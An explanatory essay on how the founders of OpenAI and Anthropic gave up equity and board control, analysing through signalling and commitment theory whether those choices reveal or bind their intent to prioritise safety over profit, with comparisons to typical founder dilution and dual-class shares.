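# Founders who gave up equity and control at OpenAI and Anthropic: what it shows about their intent to be bound

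## What the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave up

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build large AI models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude respectively. Their founders gave up things that technology founders usually keep, including shares in the company and the right to choose its directors. Their stated reason was that AI might become powerful enough to do great harm, and that its development should not depend wholly on what is most profitable. Observers still disagree about how much these choices prove. The sums involved have since become enormous, with Anthropic's value reaching about $2 trillion on 19 November 2026, its first day on the stock market, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

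### The two companies

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. It aimed to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, quoted this phrase alongside the $1 billion that OpenAI accepted from Microsoft less than four years after its founding.

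In March 2019 OpenAI announced a profit-making arm, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it said it would need for computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). It said it knew of no existing legal form that suited both the fundraising and the mission, so it created a hybrid. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, set at 100 times their investment for the first round of investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the new arm.

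That arrangement lasted until 28 October 2025, when the profit-making arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. It also received 26 percent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The restructuring removed the caps, and every shareholder now owns regular equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

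Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic: Dario Amodei (the chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (the president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) dates the founding to February 2021 and traces the split to disagreements over AI safety. Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter, Time reported in May 2024. He and his colleagues made Anthropic a public benefit corporation from the start instead of copying OpenAI's nonprofit model, and in 2023 they added a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to choose some of its directors.

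### Money, votes and the board

Equity is an ownership interest in a company, and it normally gives its holder both a financial stake and a vote. Shares become more valuable as the company does, and the holder can sell them or collect any dividends the company pays. Shareholders also elect the board of directors and decide a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the certificate of incorporation, which sets out the company's basic rules.

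In a company with one class of shares, a person with a tenth of the shares has a tenth of the money and a tenth of the votes. A company can also issue several classes with different rights, so that a person's share of the votes can differ from their share of the money. Anthropic has gone further with this than most companies. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement that a company files with the American securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, sets out five classes.

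| Class | Who holds it | Claim on money | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders | None | 50.1 percent of the total on general shareholder matters |
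| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | A few limited matters |

A Class N holder can own a large part of Anthropic with almost no say in how it is run. The trust has a great deal of say but no stake it could profit from. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* points out that buyers of Class A shares could never have voting control (enough votes to decide the outcome) on general matters, even if they all voted together, because their combined share of the vote stops at 49.9 percent.

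A company's directors appoint the chief executive, can dismiss that person, and approve the largest decisions, but they do not run the company from day to day. Whoever picks the directors therefore has indirect power over management. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* examines Anthropic's filing and finds that the trust can choose most of the board's members but cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself.

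A director or trustee is disinterested when he or she has no financial stake in the company. Disinterested directors are useful when a board has to decide whether to hold back a profitable model that may be unsafe, because directors with shares would lose money from the delay. Disinterested directors may still have other reasons to please the management, such as friendship or the wish to keep their seats.

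### Nonprofit, ordinary company, public benefit corporation

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It can charge for its work and run a surplus, but it may not give that surplus to its founders or backers, and its directors have a legal duty to serve its stated purpose. State attorneys general supervise nonprofits, which is why OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before its 2025 restructuring. An ordinary company's shareholders elect its directors and expect them to work for a financial return.

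A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with shareholders, share prices and elections like any other, but it differs in what its directors must weigh. Anthropic's directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

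A legal duty to balance profit against mission binds a board less than it may seem to. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that the public benefit corporation form gives directors "a flexibility, not a mandate". Shareholders would find it harder to sue a board that put safety ahead of profit, but Israel knew of no way for the public to sue a board that neglected safety. OpenAI's earlier arrangement was stricter on paper. A 2025 letter from Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, quoted the old operating agreement as saying that the company's duty to its mission took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Directors under that agreement could tell which goal should win in a conflict, whereas a duty to balance leaves the decision to the directors' judgment, so the outcome depends on who they are and therefore on who chose them.

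### What they gave up, and how people read it

Altman has no direct equity in the company he runs, while Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. In 2019, OpenAI allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes in the profit-making arm, and barred those who did from voting where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Anthropic gave a trust of people with no financial stake in the company the power to elect most of its board, four of seven directors when the company listed, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

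The founders gave up different things. Altman went without the money but kept the top job. Anthropic's founders kept their shares. According to Financial Express, each held between 241 and 245 million Class A shares at the end of September 2026, including certain stock options. At the offer price of $83, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. They gave up the right to choose most directors but kept a majority of the votes on other shareholder matters. OpenAI's rule on directors limited how many people could hold both a board seat and a financial stake, but it didn't require any named person to give up either.

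Some readers take all this as proof that the founders meant to bind themselves, and point to what the founders wrote at the time. OpenAI said in 2019 that it was committed "legally and personally" to its mission. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped draft Anthropic's trust, describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* a company looking for a legal design that would commit it to safety while still allowing profits for investors. The founders still talk this way now that far more money is at stake. Altman told Vanity Fair in October 2026 that if OpenAI's share price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, 2026). A month earlier he had said that OpenAI put up with its very complex structure partly because it must be able to make decisions that do not obviously serve its business or its shareholders (Exame, *Altman diz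 que IPO da OpenAI em 2026 seria "imprudente"*, 2026, in Portuguese). On the day of Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

Chief executives have reason to talk like this whether or not they are sincere, so the quotations carry limited weight. Altman's firing in November 2023 is better evidence. OpenAI's board could fire him only because of a structure that, as Time notes, he had helped to design. This suggests that he wanted more than the appearance of a constraint, although he was back in his job five days later.

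Sceptics answer that the founders gave up little. Until 2019 OpenAI was a nonprofit and had no equity to turn down. The first equity was in an organisation of about 100 people that said it was working on new technology, not commercial products. Sceptics add that other benefits made up for what the founders gave up. Altman draws a salary of around $76,000, but most of his wealth comes from holdings elsewhere, including Reddit, Stripe and the fusion company Helion.

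The most important objection for what follows is that the founders left themselves, or somebody, a way out. The OpenAI announcement that mentioned legal and personal commitment also contained the sentence "we may update our implementation as the world changes", and OpenAI did so six years later. At Anthropic, according to Morley and colleagues, a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent; they call the arrangement "a kind of modest experiment". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the company's filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post from shortly before the listing, loops (2026) could find no override in the certificate of incorporation and presumed that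 it was in the trust agreement, which was not public.

Because the trust has an exit, it binds Anthropic less tightly than a description of its powers alone would suggest. The exit does not prove bad faith. The lawyers reasonably explain that nobody had tried such a trust before and that investors needed some protection in case the trustees behaved badly.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to fire Altman when they were OpenAI directors, took neither side. They granted in The Economist in 2024 that companies may have the best of intentions, but argued that self-regulation would still prove unenforceable under the pressure of profit. Their argument separates what the founders wanted from how firmly the arrangement holds, which the dispute tends to conflate. A founder can be sincere and still sign a weak clause, while one who cares only about reputation can sign a strong one, perhaps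 because investors or recruits would not settle for less.

Altman has since come to regret refusing equity. "I should have listened to Greg," he said at the New York Times DealBook Summit in late 2026, referring to Brockman's advice to take it. He had earlier called the refusal a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing", though many people had read it as an attempt to earn trust. His regret suggests that the sacrifice turned out to be large, but it is weak evidence of how large he thought it was in 2019.

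### Four questions for every case

The cases from 2015 to 2026 are easier to compare if each has to answer the same questions.

- What did it cost when the founder chose it? A share worth billions in 2026 may have looked like a long shot in 2019, and only the earlier value can tell us about the earlier intention.
- What offset the cost? Other investments count here, and so do a better reputation, easier hiring, and any votes or powers that the founder kept.
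- Who could undo it, and by what vote? A promise that its maker can cancel alone is a statement of present policy. One that needs the consent of an outsider with different interests is much harder to drop.
- What happened when somebody tested it? Until there is a conflict over money or power, a strong rule and a weak one look the same from outside.

How much the founders gave up, and what they got that offset it, is mostly evidence about their motives, for reasons explained in the economic theory of signals. Evidence about whether the arrangement is binding comes from who can undo it and how it fared under pressure.

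### Timeline, 2015 to 2026

- December 2015: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- February 2018: Musk leaves OpenAI's board.
- March 2019: OpenAI announces its capped-profit arm and the rule that only a minority of directors may hold stakes in it.
- July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI.
- February 2021: Seven former OpenAI employees found Anthropic as a public benefit corporation.
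- 2023: Anthropic sets up the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board fires Altman, who returns as chief executive five days later.
- May 2024: Anthropic announces the first director whom the trust has elected, Jay Kreps of the data company Confluent.
- September 2025: OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, says that the nonprofit will keep control and receive a stake of more than $100 billion (Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*).
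- October 2025: OpenAI completes its restructuring, and the nonprofit becomes the OpenAI Foundation.
- June 2026: Anthropic submits a confidential draft of its registration statement to the securities regulator.
- September 2026: Altman rules out a stock market listing for OpenAI that year, as Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports.
- October 2026: Anthropic files its registration statement publicly.
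- November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

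## When a sacrifice reveals intent and when it binds

Outsiders learn little when a founder promises to put safety ahead of profit, because a founder with no such plan would promise the same. Employers have a similar problem with job applicants, who all claim to be good workers. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when an employer can learn more from something applicants pay for, such as a degree, than from anything they claim. Its model gives a test of whether a founder's sacrifice reveals intent. Whether the sacrifice also limits what the founder can do later is a separate question, and the clearest work on it comes from the study of threats between states.

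### The price that separates the committed from the rest

In Spence's worked example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. The employer cannot tell them apart when hiring, but can see how much education each has. The time, effort and fees for a unit of education add up to 1 for a less productive worker and one half for a more productive worker.

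Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching *y* raises a worker's pay by 1. Less productive workers, for whom this education costs *y*, will not get it if *y* is more than 1. More productive workers, for whom it costs half of *y*, will get it if *y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore sorts the workers perfectly, although education in this example makes nobody better at the job.

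Now put founders in the workers' place. Some are committed, meaning that they would put the mission first when it conflicts with profit, and the others are not. Recruits, donors and regulators cannot see which is which. Let B stand for everything a founder gains when these people believe in the commitment. A sacrifice separates the two kinds of founder only if

cost to the committed ≤ B < cost to the uncommitted

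If B is 100, a sacrifice that costs committed founders 60 and uncommitted founders 150 passes the test, because only committed founders will make it. If the costs are 60 and 90, both groups make the sacrifice, so outsiders learn nothing from it. If the costs are 120 and 300, neither group makes it.

A bigger sacrifice is not always better evidence. In Spence's example, raising the education requirement from 1.1 units to 1.9 sorts the workers no better and only makes the productive ones spend more on education. If education cost both groups the same, no requirement could sort them, and everyone might still get the education for fear of earning less without it. Sorting also fails if education comes only in lumps of one unit or three, because one is too little to sort anybody and three is more than the productive workers will take on. Founders may face the same difficulty. A stake in a new research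 group can be worth too little for refusing it to prove anything, while a stake in the same organisation ten years later can be too valuable for even a committed person to refuse.

Giving up equity is a smaller sacrifice for committed founders because they care less about personal wealth compared with the mission. The reason is more direct for control of the board, since founders who mean to keep a promise lose little by letting other people enforce it, while those who mean to break it lose everything they hoped to gain by doing so. Even committed founders lose something when they give up control, because directors make mistakes and founders may trust their own judgment more.

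Spence adds that the same signal can be informative about one ability and useless for judging another. This seriously limits what refused equity can show, because refusing it is easy for anyone who does not care much about money, including a person who cares a great deal about power or fame. The refusal is decent evidence that a founder is not motivated by money, but much weaker evidence that the founder would accept a board's decision to hold back a model.

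AI founders are also harder to read than the job applicants in Spence's model. Spence's employers hire many people, learn how good they are, and correct their beliefs before hiring again. Very few founders of large AI companies have refused equity, and outsiders may wait years for a conflict that shows what the refusal meant. But Spence's applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. A founder who asks investors and regulators for trust every year has such a reputation to protect, so the founder's word alone should count for somewhat more than an applicant's.

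A founder's sacrifice can be a signal even if he isn't trying to impress anyone. The workers in Spence's model need not think of themselves as sending signals; they get an education because it raises their wages. Similarly, a founder can truthfully say that he turned down shares for some unrelated reason, and outsiders can still ask which kind of founder would find that easy to do.

### How wealth spoils the test

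A billion dollars matters less to somebody who already has a billion. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, a formula in which each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Under that formula, forgoing a sum S costs a person with wealth W

ln((W + S) / W)

If utility is logarithmic in wealth, a person worth $1 billion who forgoes another $1 billion loses ln 2, or about 0.69, units of utility, while a person worth $1 million who forgoes the same amount loses ln 1,001, or about 6.9. The sacrifice is about ten times as large for the poorer person, regardless of how committed either of them is.

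This can reverse the evidence. Suppose that commitment halves the pain of forgoing money and that B is worth 2 units to everyone. An uncommitted billionaire would turn down the equity, because doing so would lose them only 0.69 units. A committed founder with $1 million would lose about 3.5 units by refusing, and so would keep the shares. An observer who took refusal as a sign of commitment would misjudge both.

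The example assumes that B, the reward for being trusted, is worth the same to rich and poor founders. A trusted founder gains respect, goodwill from regulators and a say in how AI develops, and a rich person probably wants these at least as much as a poor one. If the only reward were money, the billionaire would care less about it too, and much of the distortion would disappear. Altman had substantial investments outside OpenAI, so his refusal of equity needs to be adjusted for his wealth before anyone treats it as evidence of his intent.

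The odds matter as well as the sum, because nobody offered the founders of a nonprofit a guaranteed billion dollars. If early equity had only a 1 percent chance of becoming worth $1 billion and was otherwise worthless, the expected loss from refusing it would be about 0.07 units for the person with $1 million and 0.007 for the billionaire. Either of them might refuse it even if B were quite small.

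### How far one sacrifice should move an observer

Real sacrifices seldom separate people as cleanly as Spence's example does. Some committed founders keep their shares because they have families or other causes to support, and some uncommitted founders give theirs up because they are already rich. Observers therefore need to know how much more common the sacrifice is among committed founders than among uncommitted ones.

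Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a founder is as likely to be committed as not. Suppose also that 60 percent of committed founders would make the sacrifice and 30 percent of uncommitted founders would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67

In a group of 200 founders, half of them committed, 60 committed and 30 uncommitted founders would make the sacrifice. Seeing a founder make it would therefore raise the probability that they were committed from one half to two thirds, but a third of those who made it would still be uncommitted.

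The answer depends heavily on the assumption that 30 percent of uncommitted founders would make the sacrifice. If 55 percent would, perhaps because most of them are wealthy, the probability that the founder is committed rises only to about 0.52. The starting probability also matters, since a sceptic who began at 0.2 would reach only 0.33 with the original figures and would still think the founder probably uncommitted. A second sacrifice of the same strength would take the first observer from 0.67 to 0.8, but only if it were independent evidence. If both sacrifices are easy because the founder is rich, together they should count for little more than one.

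All these percentages are invented. Nobody has a sample of founders whose commitment is known, so anyone who says that refusing equity proves sincerity, or that it proves nothing, is guessing how often insincere founders would refuse it too.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

Governments that threaten war have the same problem with bluffing. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a leader can make a threat believable. A leader can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which is expensive whether or not anybody fights. Or a leader can tie hands by making the threat in public, so that voters will punish a retreat. Once a challenge comes, a pure sunk cost doesn't affect whether fighting is better than giving way, but tied hands do. A leader who ties hands also loses nothing if no challenge comes. In *International Institutions*, Martin (2010) credits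 Fearon with clarifying the distinction between signalling and commitment, which scholars had often muddled.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why anybody would want fewer options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to take seriously its threat to stand and fight. Schelling also gave the example of a company's legal capacity to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money, because lenders could not enforce its promises. By that standard, the public benefit corporation form gives outsiders little power to hold a company to its commitments, since Anthropic's own general counsel knew of no way for the public to sue a board that neglected safety.

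Forgone equity is mainly a sunk cost. The founder is poorer by the same amount whether or not he later keeps his promises, and he can still order a rushed launch without owning shares. Giving up equity does change his later incentives a little, because he will not get richer if the launch succeeds, but he can still act on other motives, such as wanting to beat a rival.

Giving up board seats mainly ties the founder's hands. Most of the time this has little effect on him, because he and the directors agree or the matter is too small to fight over. When they disagree about something large, the directors can refuse approval or replace the chief executive. The founder may then be more tightly bound than Fearon's leader, who can always back down and accept the voters' anger. If the directors are willing to use their power and the founder cannot take it back, he may have no way to get what he wants.

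Altman's refusal of equity is therefore mostly evidence about his motives, while Anthropic's trust mostly constrains what its founders can do. But accepting a constraint also reveals something about the people who accept it. Altman agreed to a board that could dismiss him, and Anthropic's founders accepted the trust when they could have kept all the board seats.

### What a way back does to the price

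A sacrifice that a founder may be able to reverse costs less than it appears to. The cost falls by the amount the founder could recover multiplied by the chance of recovering it. If a founder turns down shares worth $1 billion and has a 40 percent chance of later receiving shares worth $700 million, the expected recovery is $280 million and the real cost is $720 million. If the founder expects to wait years for the recovery, it is worth less and the real cost is higher.

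Being able to undo a sacrifice can also stop it from distinguishing committed founders from uncommitted ones, because the uncommitted are more likely to undo it. Suppose that B is 70 and that a permanent sacrifice would cost committed founders 50 and uncommitted founders 100. Only committed founders would make it, since only their cost is below B. Now suppose that each founder can try to undo the sacrifice later and recover everything. If committed founders would succeed 10 percent of the time, their expected cost falls to 45. If uncommitted founders would succeed half of the time because they push harder, theirs falls to 50. Both groups would then make the sacrifice, so it would no longer distinguish them.

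Equity is especially open to this because a board can grant it at any time. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) sorts costs by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what happens afterwards, which adds two types to Fearon's. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, as when the United States builds a nuclear base abroad and must keep paying for its upkeep. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover some of them by keeping the promise.

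Quek stresses that real signals mix these types. The base is a sunk cost when it is built and an installment cost every year after that. Refusing equity is similar. The shares that a founder turned down in the early years are gone, but going without shares next year is a new sacrifice, which the founder can stop making. Quek points out that a sender who can stop the installments has a commitment problem, and may need tied hands to be believable. For a founder, that would mean a rule that forbids the board to grant the shares later, or at least requires the consent of someone who would rather the board didn't grant them.

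Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each type of signal. Sunk costs, tied hands and installments made a signal more credible only when the cost was high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. If people judge founders the same way, giving up a stake in a small research organisation would have persuaded few people at the time and become impressive only as the stake grew in value.

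### Why a selfish founder might choose a nonprofit

OpenAI's founders gave up all ownership in 2015 by setting it up as a nonprofit. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that nonprofits exist largely to solve a problem of trust. He used the term "nondistribution constraint" for the ban on distributing a surplus to the people in control.

The ban on distributing profits is most useful where customers or donors cannot check what they are paying for. A person who gives money for famine relief abroad will probably never find out how much food arrived. The owners of a profit-making relief company could deliver less and pocket the difference. Managers of a nonprofit have less reason to try, since the law forbids them to keep what they save. Donors can therefore trust the organisation somewhat more without knowing the character of its managers. Hansmann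 also recognised that a nonprofit struggles to raise capital because it cannot sell shares, and that its managers have less reason to keep costs down. OpenAI gave the difficulty of raising capital as its reason for creating a profit-making arm in 2019.

The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer went further in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001), building a model in which entirely self-interested entrepreneurs choose nonprofit status because it makes other people trust them. The entrepreneur sells something whose quality the buyer cannot check or write into a contract, and can skimp on quality after the buyer has paid. In a nonprofit, he can enjoy the savings only as perks, such as a nicer office or shorter hours, which are worth less to him than cash.

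In a made-up example, good service costs $150 to provide and poor service costs $50. Customers will pay $400 for service they expect to be good and $150 for service they expect to be poor. Providing poor service also damages the entrepreneur's reputation, a loss he values at $60.

- In an ordinary company that charges $400, he earns $250 by serving customers well. By skimping he earns $350 less the $60, or $290, so he skimps. Customers see this coming and pay only $150, which leaves him $100 before the damage to his name.
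- In a nonprofit he can take the surplus only as perquisites, worth half as much to him as cash. Good service at $400 gives him $125. Skimping gives him $175 less the $60, or $115, so he serves customers well. They can expect this, and they pay the full $400.

He does better with the nonprofit, at $125, than he could with the company, even though he doesn't care about anyone else's welfare. The same logic applies to donors and employees, who also give money or effort before they can see how the organisation will use it. A laboratory could have chosen nonprofit status only to attract scarce researchers, and people who knew only about that choice could not have told its founders from idealists.

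The constraint works even though the entrepreneur is selfish, but only while he cannot remove it. If he could turn the nonprofit into an ordinary company next year and take the surplus in cash, he would again profit from skimping, and customers who foresaw the conversion would stop paying the higher price.

Hansmann, Glaeser and Shleifer explain how an organisation can protect the people who deal with it, but a dangerous AI model might harm people who never bought anything from the company that built it. Customers might pay extra for a chatbot that doesn't cheat them, but they have less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. The trust that makes a nonprofit profitable for its founder therefore may not extend to the risks that OpenAI and Anthropic say they worry about most.

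### Costly signals from AI companies

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Toner was then an OpenAI director, and Axios (2023) listed the brief among the sources of tension between the board and Altman before his firing.

The brief is mostly about governments, which can misread one another's intentions over military AI, but one of its three case studies covers companies that release large language models. The brief sorts costs into the same four kinds as Quek does. Its examples are policies and technical investments, but founders' sacrifices fit the same categories.

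| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Examples from CSET | What a founder might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start, whatever happens later | Large investments in facilities for testing AI | Refuse shares with no way to get them later |
| Tying hands | Later, if the sender breaks the promise | Public commitments to test and evaluate models | Let disinterested trustees elect the directors |
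| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Continued verification of AI systems, accounting for the chips in data centres | Turn down a new grant of shares every year |
| Reducible | At the start, with some of it recoverable | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | Pay for safety work that may later attract customers |

CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something "if they back down or fail to make good on their initial promise". This definition fits tied hands well, but it fits sunk costs badly because the sender has already incurred them and doesn't recover them by keeping the promise. On a strict reading, Altman's lack of shares would therefore hardly count as a costly signal, though it clearly could under Spence's definition.

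Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared two acts by AI companies. One was OpenAI's publication of a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, which set out the model's risks and the tests the company had run. Researchers liked it, but *Decoding Intentions* judges that it did little to persuade people more broadly of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a fairly low-key research preview, but its success alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. OpenAI's deliberate signal of caution therefore came during a rush that the company had started unintentionally. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* says that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments.

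The brief judged Anthropic more favorably for holding back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. It classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic accepted the possible loss of future revenue, and argued that the company did so to encourage responsible norms, not to win a larger share of the market later.

That reading is plausible, since a company that cared only about revenue would have found the delay more painful. But outsiders could not see how much revenue Anthropic had lost or how ready Claude was for paying customers, so a delay for caution can look to them like a delay for ordinary product reasons. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists "fakeability", meaning how easily a signal can be sent without doing what it stands for, among the properties that determine a signal's quality. It also warns that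 a signal's meaning can drift as companies respond to perverse incentives. System cards are open to both problems, since a careless company can publish a long one, and a document that every company publishes does not distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

Anthropic's delay was also a sacrifice that it could stop making. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that Anthropic would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as being at the frontier. The post counts this among several broken or quietly abandoned commitments. A more charitable explanation is that the leaders meant what they said and changed their minds as competition grew. Under either explanation, nothing bound them to keep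 holding back, which is the weakness Quek identified in installment costs.

Anthropic made a larger sacrifice of the same type in 2026. On 7 April it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic instead gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before less careful developers had similar models. Anthropic thus both described the risks in detail and held the product back, two acts that CSET had studied separately. The combination was harder to fake than a system card alone, because everyone could see that the model was not on general sale. Anthropic probably recovered some of what it gave up through a better reputation and closer relations with the partners,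 and it could still change its decision.

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Toner, who had left the board nearly three years earlier, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that slowing down meant laboratories should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, and not that they should accept a delay of fixed length. Axios saw no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would take that long before going ahead with new models, and expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts lasted.

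## How much equity and control technology founders usually keep

Giving up equity or control shows something about a founder's intentions only if he could have kept it. Most technology founders lose control of the board to their investors, so the choices at OpenAI and Anthropic should be compared with what other founders keep, both while they depend on private investors and after their companies go public.

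### How a founder's share shrinks

A young company usually raises money by creating new shares and selling them to investors. The founder keeps the same number of shares, but they make up a smaller part of the total. If everyone agrees the company is worth P before investors put in I, the investors receive I / (P + I) of it. Each existing shareholder's percentage shrinks to P / (P + I) of what it was.

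Take a made-up company with one founder, who owns all of it at the start.

| Round | Value beforehand | Investors pay | Their share | Founder's share afterwards | Founder's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $8 million | $2 million | 20% | 80% | $8 million |
| A | $40 million | $10 million | 20% | 64% | $32 million |
| B | $200 million | $50 million | 20% | 51.2% | $128 million |
| C | $850 million | $150 million | 15% | 43.5% | $435 million |

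The founder's percentage falls by more than half, but the stake becomes over 50 times as valuable. Most founders end up with a much smaller percentage, because they share the company with co-founders and employees. According to a pay consultant cited in *Why investors want startup founders to own equity* (Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024), the median stake among male founders who had raised more than $90 million was around 6.5 percent, so the 7 percent then under discussion for Altman would have been ordinary. Dario Amodei owned about 2 percent of Anthropic shortly before its listing, partly because seven founders had split their shares roughly evenly. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* calls this one of the smallest stakes in recent decades for a founder-chief executive taking a company public.

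Founders often lose control of the board sooner than they lose their equity. Investors cannot write a contract that covers every decision a founder might make, so they ask for board seats. *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2017) describes how Lew Cirne lost control of Wily Technology, the software company he founded in 1997. Within two years he had raised two large rounds and given investors three of the five board seats. When the company needed another round, the board replaced him with a professional chief executive. Wily later sold for $375 million, and Cirne admitted he could never have achieved this himself. But he regretted the decisions that had led to his replacement, and at his next company he funded the business himself for as long as he could and kept control of the board.

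Noam Wasserman, a business scholar, drew on surveys of 6,130 American start-ups. Founders owned more than half of the equity in 41 percent of them, but founders and other insiders held more than half of the board seats in only 21 percent. He found no significant correlation between the two, so a founder can own most of a company and still answer to a board that investors control.

Boards use this power. *When Founders are Replaced* (Wasserman, 2012) reports that about half of founders were no longer chief executive a little over four years after founding, and that the board had started the change in 73 percent of those cases. *The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2011) reports that in a separate sample of 212 start-ups, fewer than a quarter of founders were still in charge when their companies went public.

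### How dual-class shares give control back

Founders who are still in charge when their company goes public can regain much of the control they lost. Early investors usually hold preferred shares with negotiated rights, including board seats. When the company lists, these shares normally convert into ordinary shares and those rights lapse. Control then depends on how many votes each share carries.

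In a dual-class company, some shares carry more votes than others. Founders and other insiders typically get 10 or even 20 votes for each share while the public gets one, as Fortune (2026) explained in February. If a founder owns a fraction *s* of the equity, with *k* votes per share, and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder's part of the vote is

ks / (ks + 1 − s)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder holds 64 percent of the votes with 15 percent of the equity, and a majority with anything above about 9.1 percent. With 20 votes per share, the founder needs just under 5 percent of the equity for a majority.

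| Company | Who | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2004 listing | Larry Page, Sergey Brin and chief executive Eric Schmidt | About 34% | 37.6% |
| Facebook, 2012 filing | Mark Zuckerberg | 28.2% | About 57% |
| Meta (formerly Facebook), 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% | About 61% |
| Snap, 2017 listing | Evan Spiegel and Bobby Murphy | Roughly 40% | About 88% |
| Palantir, 2020 listing | Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and Stephen Cohen | Can fall to a small minimum | Just under 50% |
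| SpaceX, 2026 filing | Elon Musk | 42% to 50% | 85.1% |

The gap between the Google founders' share of the equity and their share of the votes was small in 2004 because most earlier investors and employees also had ten-vote shares. These shares drop to one vote when their owners sell them on the market, so the owners who sell most slowly gain a larger share of the votes. Page and Brin later had just over half the votes together. Zuckerberg benefited in the same way. His share of the equity has fallen by more than half since Facebook's filing, but his share of the votes is slightly higher than the 57 percent he had then. That 57 percent included proxies from other early shareholders, which he no longer needs.

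Snap went further and sold shares with no votes to the public. Palantir gave its three founders a special class of shares with a variable number of votes, which raises their total to just under half as long as they together keep a minimum number of shares. Anthropic's Class F share resembles Palantir's more than Google's, because the founders' percentage of the votes does not depend on how much equity they keep.

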